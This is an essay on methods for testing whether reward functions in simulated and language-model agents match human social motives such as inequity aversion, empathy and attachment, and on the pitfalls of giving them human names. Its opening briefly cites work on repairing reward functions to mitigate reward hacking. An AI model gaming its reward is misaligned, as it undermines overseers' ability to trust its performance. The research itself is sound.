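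The length of training can matter too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new agents trained on repaired reward functions did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose simulation, performance fell when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. An agent that gives to others after a million training steps but stops after ten million would be hard to interpret, so researchers should choose several training lengths beforehand and report the results for each.

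### An allocation test for inequity aversion

Once a fresh agent gives, the next task is to find out what its reward depends on. In one test, the agent chooses between pairs of payoffs, with its own payoff written first. The pairs are chosen at random, so the agent has nothing to retaliate against. The table shows what each pair is worth under five candidate rewards. The Fehr–Schmidt column uses an α of 0.8 for being behind and a β of 0.4 for being ahead. The altruist adds two-thirds of the other's payoff to its own, and the spiteful agent subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own.

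| (Self, other) | Own payoff | Group total | Fehr–Schmidt | Altruism | Spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 | 10 | 5 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| (5, 9) | 5 | 14 | 1.8 | 11 | 0.5 |
| (9, 5) | 9 | 14 | 7.4 | 12.3 | 6.5 |
| (7, 7) | 7 | 14 | 7 | 11.7 | 3.5 |

Some of the comparisons are useless. All five rewards favour (7, 7) over (5, 5), and all five favour (9, 5) over (5, 5).

Choosing between (9, 5) and (7, 7) is a poor test of fairness because the inequity-averse agent takes the unequal split, as do the selfish, altruistic and spiteful agents. The inequity-averse agent values (9, 5) at 7.4 and (7, 7) at 7, and would choose equality only if β were above 0.5. An agent rewarded for the group total has no preference, so this pair distinguishes only that agent from the others. The same is true of (5, 9) against (7, 7) and (5, 9) against (9, 5).

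The best pair of options is (5, 5) and (5, 9), where the agent can give the other 4 more without getting less itself. The inequity-averse and spiteful agents choose (5, 5), the altruist and the group-total agent choose (5, 9), and the selfish agent has no preference.

Choices among these four allocations can't separate inequity aversion from spite, because both rank the allocations in the same order. Separating them requires a second free gift, one that narrows the gap with a poorer agent. Moving from (9, 1) to (9, 5) raises the Fehr–Schmidt value from 5.8 to 7.4 but lowers the spiteful value from 8.5 to 6.5.

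| Reward | (5, 5) or (5, 9) | (9, 1) or (9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | No preference | No preference |
| Group total or altruism | Gives | Gives |
| Fehr–Schmidt | Withholds | Gives |
| Spite | Withholds | Withholds |

Real evolved rewards may fit none of these rows. For example, some of the Prisoner's Dilemma agents disliked both inequality and their partner's earnings. With both coefficients at −0.5, they would withhold the first gift and have no preference about the second.

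Free gifts are also useful for examining a reward network directly. The agent's own payoff is the same either way, so a researcher can enter the two sets of totals into the network and see which gives the higher intrinsic reward, without weighing that reward against apples. The agent must have access to both payoffs, or to signs of them. Kanagawa and Doya's prey don't, because their reward depends on how close a neighbour is, not on how well it has eaten.

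Both gifts should raise the group total by the same amount from the same starting point, such as from 10 to 14. The small cap network described earlier gets its highest reward at a total of 10, so it withholds both gifts and looks spiteful. If the second gift went from (4, 0) to (4, 3) instead, the network would make that gift but still withhold the first, which would look like inequity aversion. Repeating the test at several totals would reveal the cap.

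### Fitting formulas and testing them elsewhere

With more allocations, researchers can estimate the coefficients instead of only sorting agents into types. Under Boltzmann rationality, an agent picks A over B with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k\,[U(A)-U(B)]}}$$

*U* is the value a formula gives each allocation, and *k* is the agent's precision. The agent chooses at random when *k* is 0 and almost always takes the higher-valued allocation when *k* is large. With *k* at 1, the Fehr–Schmidt coefficients above give a 96% chance of choosing (5, 5) over (5, 9), while the group total gives 2%. Observing one choice of (5, 5) therefore multiplies the odds of the Fehr–Schmidt formula over the group total by about 53. Researchers fit each formula's coefficients and precision to one set of choices, then compare the probabilities the fitted formulas give to a separate set.

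The held-out choices have to come from a different game than the choices used for fitting. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) describes a language model instructed to offer a random amount between $6 and $9. The model could match human offers in a $20 dictator game, including offers held back from the fitting, but the instruction would make no sense in a $5 game. Manning and Horton built agents from instructions about levels of strategic reasoning, fitted them to one game, and later tested them on 1,500 games drawn at random from 883,320 new ones. The agents assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as the same language model did without the instructions.

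One proposed test for an evolved social reward is to fit formulas to it on two-player allocations, then test them with a third player. Suppose the agent has 7 and the other two players have either 5 and 9 or 7 each. With the same coefficients, the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives 5.8 for the unequal allocation and 7 for the equal one, while the other four rewards in the first table give both allocations the same value. Concern for the worst-off would also favour equality, so this comparison can confirm that the distribution matters, but not that inequity aversion is the reason.

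### Human models fitted to language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have fitted human economic or cognitive models to artificial agents. Most of these agents are language models, which learned from human writing, so a human-like coefficient wouldn't show that a search had rediscovered anything. The studies still show how fitting can go wrong.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the choices of Gemma-7B, a small Google model, in ultimatum games. They estimated an α of 0.454, almost exactly the human average in Nunnari and Pozzi's data, and a β of 0.542. But they also report that Gemma accepted practically any positive offer. An accepted offer sets only an upper limit on α. Accepting 1 out of 10 is worth 1 − 8α and refusing is worth 0, so a responder who accepts must have an α of at most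 0.125. The β estimate comes from how much Gemma offered, but a selfish proposer may also offer a lot to avoid a refusal.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with human participants from an earlier study. It uses three games and a formula that adds *homo moralis* preferences to inequity aversion.

| Coefficient | GPT-4o | Humans |
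|---|---|---|
| α (being behind) | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| β (being ahead) | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| κ (Kantian morality) | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o follows a fixed rule of cooperating when possible, even though its coefficients suggest a lot of guilt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, people cooperated as first mover between 18% and 43% of the time, depending on the payoffs. GPT-4o cooperated at least 94% of the time whatever the payoffs were, though it expected only about half of its opponents to do the same. Lu and colleagues present the coefficients as a summary of its behaviour, not as its true preferences. Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same tests.

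Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, and the researchers make it manageable by assuming a particular form for each part. Up to a constant, the agent's utility is

$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y| + \theta_{env}\,E$$

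*X* is the agent's own money, *Y* is its partner's, and *E* is an environmental outcome. The weights show how much the agent cares about money, its partner's share of it, equality and the environment. The researchers also estimate how precisely the agent chooses, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how often it acts at random and whether it tends to repeat itself. If an agent contributes little to a public good, they can then compare selfishness and short-sightedness as explanations.

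One study tested three recent language models in three social dilemmas. The prompt disclosed the rules each partner followed, so wrong guesses about the partner mattered less. A model fitted to the language models' choices in one dilemma had some power to predict their choices in the others. Preferences estimated from ten established choice tasks and five new ones, including allocation tasks like those above, did not consistently predict behaviour in the dilemmas. A good result on an allocation test may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent acts when several aims conflict.

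The form of the utility also limits what the researchers can find. The Fehr–Schmidt formula with α at 0.8 and β at 0.4 can be rewritten as 1.2*X* − 0.2*Y* − 0.6|*X* − *Y*|, which has a negative weight on *Y*. Abels and colleagues don't allow negative weights on *Y*, so their model can't exactly represent anyone who minds being behind more than being ahead, as the average person does.

Other studies question whether a fitted coefficient reflects the agent or the way the test is presented. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated attitudes to risk in twelve models and found that the estimates changed with the wording of the prompt in ways stable preferences would not. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, strongly affects how it divides money. A reinforcement learner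 has no prompt, but researchers could run an equivalent test by moving the buttons or changing the colours.

An agent can also reproduce a human pattern of behaviour without the human motive. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve language models with human data, and none cooperated at a human rate in Prisoner's Dilemmas. But a Roth–Erev learner, a simple algorithm that has no social preferences and repeats actions that have earned it rewards, cooperated in 42% of rounds of the repeated game, within the human range of 20% to 50%.

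Beating a weak alternative isn't much evidence for a human model either. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of polite speech in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. In this model, a speaker balances informativeness, kindness and how they come across. Its average squared error on held-out data was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for coefficients chosen at random. That shows the fitting worked, but a different set of goals might have predicted the answers better. Murthy and colleagues say these human goals may not be the ones that best describe language models.

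### Can the agent look away?

Batson's experiments separated personal distress from empathic concern by letting some participants leave. In an agent version, the agent would be next to a partner in trouble and have a shutter that blocks all signs of the partner's condition. Suppose the partner suffers for ten steps unless the agent helps. Helping ends the suffering at once but lowers the agent's reward by 2, while closing the shutter lowers it by 0.1. An agent driven by distress also loses 1 for each step in which signs of the suffering reach it, while an agent driven by concern loses 1 for every step of suffering, whether or not signs reach it.

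| Action | Distress | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −10 | −10 |
| Help | −2 | −2 |
| Close the shutter | −0.1 | −10.1 |

Both agents help when there is no shutter, but when there is one, the distressed agent closes it instead of helping, while the concerned agent still helps. The partner must be useless to the agent in every other way, or the agent may help because it has learned that a healthy partner brings food.

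The agent needs to perceive the partner's condition and to learn that helping ends the suffering while the shutter only hides it. The inputs to its reward must also allow either a social drive or a substitute to evolve. Wang and colleagues' networks always receive every player's true totals, so no shutter could block them, and any regard for others would look like concern. Kanagawa and Doya's prey can always block their own view by turning their backs. In both cases, the researchers' choice of inputs would decide the result before evolution began. A fair test would give the reward network both the visible signs and an estimate of the partner's condition that persists out of sight, and let evolution set the weight of each.

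Yoshida and Man (2025) ran part of this experiment with hand-built rewards in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that has none. The agent's drive measures how far its energy is from a healthy level, and its reward is the reduction in that drive. Letting the agent observe the partner's energy did not make it share. It shared reliably only when the researchers added half the partner's drive to its own.

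In a later version, the agent could see only the partner's outward expression. It learned how its own energy levels produced its expressions, then used that relationship to infer the partner's energy. In one environment, pairs survived for about 2,150 steps on average when this inferred energy was added to their drive, versus about 350 when the agent only observed the partner. But pairs still lasted about 1,630 steps when the inference network was untrained and its readings were essentially arbitrary. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and can't yet fully explain it. So an agent can keep its partner alive even when its reward doesn't measure the partner's need accurately.

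Yoshida and Man's agent had no way to stop perceiving its partner, but a future experiment could add a shutter to the environment. The experimenters would have to decide what the agent infers about its partner when the shutter is closed and no expression arrives. If it infers that the partner is fine, closing the shutter relieves it, and the reward behaves like distress. If it keeps its last estimate, closing the shutter brings no relief, and the reward behaves like concern.

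Researchers could also erase the agent's memory of the partner whenever the agent leaves. This would be a stronger version of the experiment in which Stocks and colleagues led participants to expect that they would forget. An agent whose reward depends on its own estimate of the partner's condition would learn that leaving brings relief, while one whose reward depends on the partner's true condition would still help.

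### A stranger who looks the same

To test for attachment, researchers could raise an agent with one companion, replace the companion with a stranger that looks identical, and later bring the companion back. This is a proposal based on Ainsworth's separations and reunions:

1. A fresh agent grows up with companion A. A never provides food or protection, so its presence has no practical value.
2. The researchers remove A and measure how much food the agent gives up to look for it.
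3. They introduce stranger B, which has the same appearance and behaviour.
4. They remove B and return A.
5. They repeat the separations with a predator nearby.

An agent can't respond to the swap if it can't perceive any difference between A and B, so each needs a mark of identity, such as a distinctive call. Researchers should check that the agent can use this mark, for instance by hiding food where A's call comes from and not where B's does. If the agent can't learn this, the swap can't test whether it is attached to A. If it learns the difference and still treats A and B alike, it isn't attached to A.

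| What motivates the agent | When B arrives | When A returns |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to A | Still searches for A | Settles, most clearly under threat |
| Need for company | Settles | Settles no more than it did with B |
| Learned value from food | Ignores B until B brings food | Ignores A if A brings none |
| Companion potential | A trained agent gives up no food for B | Gives up no food for A |

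The agent may also have an inborn liking for A's particular call. To rule this out, the researchers can raise half the agents with A and half with B, all with the same reward function. If the reward produces attachment, each agent should prefer the companion it grew up with. This requires a reward function that depends on the agent's past, through either its own memory or input from a learned recognizer. Zheng and colleagues' network receives the whole history, so it could in principle do this, given suitable inputs. Kanagawa and Doya's prey and Wang and colleagues' networks could not pass this test, because neither reward function receives an input that identifies the same individual over time.

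Searching for the companion is also an imperfect measure. An agent that has learned that searching never works may stay still, like an avoidant infant. Researchers can record a simulated agent's intrinsic reward at every step and see whether it falls at separation even when the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

### Testing the tests with planted rewards

Researchers should measure how often these tests identify a known reward before using them on an unknown one. They can write a set of reward functions, train agents on each, and give the agents to analysts who don't know which reward each agent was trained on. The analysts apply the tests, and the researchers count how often the analysts label each reward correctly and record what they mistake it for.

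The two free gifts show why this is necessary. Suppose agents with a preference make the wrong choice 10% of the time, and the selfish agent chooses at random because the gifts don't affect it. One rule labels an agent inequity-averse if it withholds the first gift in at least two of three trials and gives the second in at least two of three. A stricter rule requires at least eight of ten trials for each gift.

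| Planted reward | Labelled inequity-averse, most of three | Labelled inequity-averse, eight of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr–Schmidt | 94% | 86% |
| Altruism | 3% | Almost 0% |
| Own payoff | 25% | 0.3% |

The first rule would label a quarter of selfish agents inequity-averse. If only one in twenty discovered rewards were inequity-averse and the rest were selfish, about five in six agents with that label would be selfish. The stricter rule misses more inequity-averse agents but mislabels few selfish ones.

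These percentages hold only if the trials are independent. A selfish learner may settle on one button by accident and press it in all ten trials, so each trial should use a separately trained agent.

Kin-weighted rewards make good planted cases because they can look like several others. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé give each agent a genotype and the reward

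$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h_{ij}\, r_j$$

where *h* is the share of genes that agents *i* and *j* have in common. Genotypes 1111 and 1110 match in three places out of four, so each agent adds three-quarters of the other's payoff to its own. In Prisoner's Dilemmas, agents learned to cooperate with a partner when *h* was greater than the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the partner. Biologists know this condition as Hamilton's rule.

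This reward equals the group total between clones, where *h* is 1, and the agent's own payoff between agents with no genes in common. When *h* is two-thirds, it matches the altruism reward in the first table, and an agent that is ahead makes exactly the same choices as the Fehr–Schmidt agent with a β of 0.4. To tell the two apart, the tests need to include allocations where the agent is behind, as well as partners of different relatedness.

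The agents also have to recognize whom they are playing. In the paper's first experiment, they could tell opponents apart, although they never saw the genotypes. In the second, they used one strategy for everybody and cooperated more when relatives lived close together. An agent from the second experiment would be just as generous to an unrelated newcomer as to a relative, so analysts could easily mistake its kin-weighted reward for general altruism.

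Parts of this calibration have already been done. Lu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o on the best choices under two known utility functions. Abels and colleagues described 23 preference profiles to language models in words and recovered the broad priorities, with some differences between models and games. But a mismatch between the recovered preference and the instruction may mean either that the language model didn't follow the instruction or that the fitting failed. A planted reward function removes some of that ambiguity because the researchers know exactly which reward the agent learned from. Testing a full set of planted social rewards this way is still a proposal.

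The acceptable error rate depends on what the test is for, and researchers should set it before they see the results. If two reward functions differ only in potential-based shaping, analysts who see only the choices of fully trained agents should do no better than chance at telling the functions apart. If they do better, the agents may not have finished learning, or the analysts may have found out which was which.

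## When does a human name claim more than the reward shows?

Researchers write a planted reward themselves, so its label is correct, but someone has to choose a label for a discovered reward. People often choose it before anyone runs a test, when a programmer names a variable or a viewer watches a recording of the agents.

### Names chosen before the results

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, accused AI researchers of fooling themselves with the names in their programs. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program needs to demonstrate. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then checking whether it still seems to carry out any part of understanding.

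The same exercise works on evolved and learned rewards. The table describes four rewards from earlier sections without naming a human motive. The last row follows Wang and colleagues' interpretation of their Cleanup network.

| What the reward does | Tempting label | What the label wrongly implies |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the time since the bird last took the same action in the same situation | Curiosity | The bird wants to learn something. In fact a familiar square pays just as well after a long enough absence. |
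| Falls as a predator in view gets closer | Fear | The penalty continues when the predator is out of sight. |
| Rises as another prey agent in view gets closer | Friendliness | It matters who the neighbour is or how it is doing. |
| Rises with the recent apples of all five players, including the agent itself | Altruism | The reward treats other players differently from the agent itself. |

A name like "fear" can be wrong for the reward but partly right for the trained agent. A prey agent that loses reward near predators may learn to avoid places where they tend to appear, even when none is in view. This avoidance looks more like fear than the penalty does, but it comes from the value the agent has learned to assign to those places.

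In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) extends McDermott's complaint to the names of tests. The General Language Understanding Evaluation and similar benchmarks covered only a narrow version of language understanding, and programs could often pass them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Yet when a program beat the human score, the press announced that machines understood language better than people.

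Measures in social games can mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues matched agents by "cooperativeness", which in Harvest meant how far an agent's return fell below the average. An agent that is bad at finding apples would also score as cooperative. Mitchell thinks such words can shape how experts think without their noticing, even when they are meant only as shorthand.

### Motives in moving shapes

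People see motives even when nobody has supplied a name. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a short stop-motion film of cardboard shapes and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The others saw living things, mostly people, though two saw birds.

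Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to interpret the shapes' movements as human actions. All but one described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and half said that two men were fighting over a woman. The viewers agreed because they responded to the same cues, not because the shapes, which were pieces of cardboard, had motives. Two shapes that often moved together seemed to be allies, and a disc that went into the house during a fight seemed frightened.

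A third group of 44 watched the film backwards, and all but two still saw human actions. Their stories varied much more, from a prisoner escaping his executioner to parents arguing over a child. The questions may have encouraged viewers to see human actions by asking what kind of person each shape was.

Kanagawa and Doya's prey are circles, and a recording of them gathering could easily look like companionship. Several viewers may agree on this only because they are reacting to the same movements, and circles that each follow the food could also move this way. Still, avoiding human words completely is impractical. Heider and Simmel wrote that their shapes "fight" and "chase" because a purely geometrical account would have been too hard to follow.

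### One word for several things

Some labels, such as "altruistic", are ambiguous even when everyone agrees on what the agent does. Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's, so a bacterium can be altruistic. Psychologists such as Batson use the word for motives like empathic concern. In research on social games, it often means that a player puts positive weight on other players' payoffs.

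An agent that cleans the river in Cleanup under a shared reward network may fit one definition of altruism and not another. If Wang and colleagues are right about the weights, it has the positive weight that one definition requires. Whether it is a biological altruist depends on whether we count the agent's policy or the reward network. Cleaning puts the policy at a disadvantage against its teammates' policies, but the reward network that all five agents share gains from the cleaning and loses nothing. Checking whether the agent meets the psychologists' definition would require the shutter test or something like it.

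LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that AI researchers and companies benefit from this kind of ambiguity. A paper gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition, readers take it in the everyday sense, and the writers can retreat to the definition if anyone objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", whether or not the writers intend to deceive, as long as the misunderstanding was foreseeable. They say scare quotes and footnotes do not solve the problem, and they recommend literal descriptions.

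Their main examples are words such as "hallucination" and "reasoning", which appear in product announcements and headlines. A paper about agents on a grid has fewer readers and less money at stake, so the harm is probably smaller. The harm would grow if a developer used the same reward in a product and advertised it as empathy.

Literal description can't be an absolute rule, since "reward" is itself a metaphor. LaCroix and colleagues accept this metaphor because it helped researchers move ideas between animal learning, computer science and the study of dopamine neurons without treating brains and programs as the same. They also recall the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria for turning an everyday concept into a scientific one, which require the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple.

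"Inequity aversion in Fehr and Schmidt's sense" is a fairly good name by these criteria, because the formula is short and makes predictions that could turn out to be false. "Attachment" would be a poor name for the positive weight on neighbours in the prey's reward. That weight is exact and simple, but it is too unlike the everyday idea of attachment as a bond with one individual.

### Motives the search could not have found

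Gratitude could not have evolved in Wang and colleagues' reward networks, because their only inputs were payoffs. Such inputs allow only a few motives. People would call it goodwill if the reward rises when another agent's payoff goes up, ill will if it falls, indifference if it stays the same, and comparison if the response depends on how much the agent itself has.

When a payoff-reading network evolves to reward others' gains, the search has selected goodwill over ill will and comparison, but not over the many motives that the researchers left out. A survey has the same limitation if its only answers are "I like her", "I dislike her" and "it depends". If most people tick "I like her", we learn that they like her, but not that affection matters more to them than gratitude or duty.

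A human-looking result is also more likely when the inputs come from a theory of human behaviour, such as Fehr and Schmidt's. Researchers could learn more from which inputs the search uses if they added some that the theory doesn't mention, such as a neighbour's colour, its distance, how long it has been in view and a number drawn at random. If separate runs keep relying on payoffs and ignore the rest, that is a finding. If the random number affects the reward as much as a neighbour's payoff does, the payoff's effect needs no social explanation.

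### Reasoning backwards from a resemblance

Even with a rich set of inputs, many different rewards can resemble the same human drive. Neuroscientists face a version of this problem when they see activity in a brain region and conclude that a particular mental process is occurring, because the region was active in earlier studies of that process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference. It is logically invalid, because other processes may activate the same region, but it can still provide some evidence.

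Poldrack used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons to study a part of the brain near Broca's area, which is known for its role in language.

| Type of comparison | Region active | Region inactive | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 166 | 703 | 19% |
| Not language | 199 | 2,154 | 8% |

Activity in this region was about 2.3 times as common in the language studies. If we assume at first that a task is equally likely to involve language or not, activity there raises the probability that it does from 50% to 69%. By a common convention, that is weak evidence. The ratio was 4.5 for a smaller, more specific region and only 1.7 for a larger one.

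The press can be much less careful. In 2011 the *New York Times* published an article claiming that people literally love their iPhones, partly because of activity in the insula. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied in a letter that insula activity could reflect several different mental processes. The insula also responded when women's partners were in pain, so the same scan could have been interpreted as evidence of sympathy.

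Poldrack notes that inferences from behaviour have the same weakness. Many different rewards lead agents to huddle, so huddling, like activity in a large brain region, is weak evidence for any one of them. Withholding a free gift from a richer agent but not from a poorer one is more specific evidence, because fewer rewards lead to both choices.

The problem also affects the human side of the comparison. One of Poldrack's examples is a study in which people punished others who had cheated them. The researchers inferred from activity in the dorsal striatum that punishing was rewarding. If a simulated agent evolves a reward for punishing cheats, the case for its resemblance to people depends partly on how sound that inference is.

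### How often chance produces a human pattern

Suppose a reward function has two social coefficients. One determines how the agent's reward changes when someone ahead of it gains, and the other how it changes when someone behind it gains. Their signs alone allow four combinations.

| Someone ahead gains | Someone behind gains | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Reward falls | Reward rises | Inequity aversion |
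| Reward rises | Reward rises | Altruism |
| Reward falls | Reward falls | Spite |
| Reward rises | Reward falls | Respect for rank |

If each sign is random, like a coin toss, one reward in four shows the pattern of inequity aversion. The chance that at least four of five independent runs show it is

$$5\left(\tfrac14\right)^4\left(\tfrac34\right)+\left(\tfrac14\right)^5=\tfrac{16}{1024}=\tfrac{1}{64}$$

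That is a reasonable argument against luck if the researchers named inequity aversion in advance. All four patterns have a human label, so a researcher who waits for the results can use whichever label fits. The chance that some pattern appears in at least four of five runs is 4/64, or one in sixteen.

A looser definition makes random rewards even more likely to qualify as inequity averse. Dridi and Akçay's formula has one coefficient for the partner's payoff and another for inequality in either direction. If any negative inequality coefficient is enough, half of all random rewards qualify, and at least four of five random runs will qualify nearly 19% of the time. A stricter definition would require the whole reward to fall when a richer partner gains and rise when a poorer one does. The share of random rewards that qualify would then return to one in four, if both coefficients are equally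 likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1 and we leave out the multiplicative term.

When the runs agree more often than expected by chance, the cause is usually selection pushing the coefficients in the same direction, though a bias in how mutations arise could have the same effect. Neither necessarily makes the reward more human. For example, all five populations in the pitfall world evolved a reward for approaching pits.

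Suppose that prey evolve a reward that rises when a neighbour with less than 20 units of food eats, and falls when a neighbour with more than 20 eats. This might help them survive, because a hungry neighbour that stays alive gives predators another target, while a well-fed one will soon have young that compete for food. If most prey have about 20 units, a neighbour with more than 20 usually has more food than the prey receiving the reward, and a neighbour with less than 20 usually has less. The estimated coefficients would then have the signs of inequity aversion.

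Each run with this pattern favours inequity aversion over random signs by a factor of four, so five such runs favour it by a factor of 1,024. But the 20-unit rule would produce the same pattern every time, so no number of these runs would favour inequity aversion over that rule.

A different experiment could distinguish inequity aversion from the 20-unit rule. Researchers would give an agent 40 units and let a neighbour with 30 eat. The agent's reward would rise under inequity aversion, because the neighbour is catching up, but fall under the 20-unit rule. If it rose, the researchers would still need the size of the coefficients to compare the agent with people, since an α of 0.01 and an α of 50 have the same sign.

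### In defence of human names

Refusing to use human words can also be a mistake. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the term "anthropodenial" for blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals. In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, de Waal (1997) describes how Binti Jua, a gorilla at a Chicago zoo, picked up a three-year-old boy who had fallen into her enclosure and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that she acted from a confused maternal instinct. De Waal points out that nobody looks for such explanations when a person rescues a dog.

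Sceptics often appeal to a rule that the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. It forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan saw his dog Tony lift a gate latch with the back of his head by accident, then repeat the action to open the gate. Someone who saw only the finished trick might think Tony understood latches, but he never learned to use his muzzle instead, even when offered biscuits. Morgan still allowed comparisons with humans. As Wynne explains in *What are Animals?*, he thought people had to start from the human mind because it was the only one they knew directly.

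De Waal argues that if two closely related species act alike, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are responsible. This supports describing gorillas in human terms, because they share recent ancestors with us. Simulated prey share no ancestors with us, so their similar behaviour needs another explanation. Distantly related species sometimes evolve similar solutions to the same problem, as humans and octopuses did with eyes, but a researcher who applies this explanation to simulated prey has to show that they faced the same problem as humans. A learning algorithm modelled on animal learning gives agents something in common with animals, but it doesn't determine what the agents find rewarding.

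De Waal's other argument, that human terms suggest predictions to test, applies more easily to simulations. Once observers suspect that a chimpanzee is deceiving others with false alarms, they can work out what evidence would show it. "Inequity aversion" is useful in the same way because it suggests the test with 40 units of food. A human label may also be the only practical summary of a network with thousands of weights, as long as people can still use it to predict what the network will reward.

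He adds that the predictions must account for how a species lives. A rhesus monkey's grin is a sign of submission, though it looks like happiness to a visitor. Similarly, someone who knew that Kanagawa and Doya's predators lived in an overhunted world would be cautious about interpreting their dislike of eating.

Wynne opposes even this careful use, because he thinks everyday psychological terms explain nothing and people mistake naming a behaviour for explaining it. The objection is weaker for simulated rewards, where researchers can check the name against the formula.

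Byrnes argues that the names of human drives are imprecise too. He calls a phrase such as "pain is bad" a rough description of innate circuits that trigger and gate one another. His phrase "drive to feel liked" also leaves out a condition, because he thinks being liked is less rewarding when it comes from someone whose approval we take for granted.

It would be unfair to reject a human label for an evolved reward just because the label is approximate. But when a label fits both a human drive and an evolved reward only approximately, it is even weaker evidence that the two are alike. Both could fit "wants to be liked" fairly well and still respond quite differently to a devoted admirer.

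### How to report a discovered reward

Researchers can keep the benefits of human names by describing the reward before they label it. For Kanagawa and Doya's prey, the description might read: "The reward rises as the nearest prey agent in a 120-degree field of view gets closer. It does not depend on that agent's identity or energy." It should also give the range of situations the agents encountered and how many runs produced the result. Readers can then judge whether "a taste for company" is a fair summary.

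Before the search, researchers should also write down the rival labels and a result that would separate them, and they must allow "none of these" as an answer. Henson (2006) recommends a similar approach for brain imaging, called "forward inference", in which researchers use different patterns of activity to distinguish competing theories. For the prey with the 20-unit rule, the rivals would include inequity aversion, spite and a fixed food threshold, and researchers would state what each predicts for an agent with 40 units.

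People who don't know where each reward came from should then choose its label. They could see graphs of how the reward responds to its inputs, with neutral names such as "input 3", but no video of the agents. The rewards they label would include evolved ones, random ones, and ones built to match the rival labels.

Suppose the raters label 12 of 20 evolved rewards inequity-averse. If they give the same label to 5 of 20 random rewards, it is 2.4 times as common among the evolved ones, which is about as informative as activity near Broca's area is as evidence of language processing. If they also give it to 11 of 20 planted food thresholds, they can barely tell inequity aversion from its substitute.

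The random rewards need the same inputs and structure as the evolved ones, because a network's structure can make some patterns more common than others. Researchers can draw the weights at random, or they can run the whole search but choose survivors at random. The second method is the better control for evolution, because it removes only selection and keeps any bias in the mutations.
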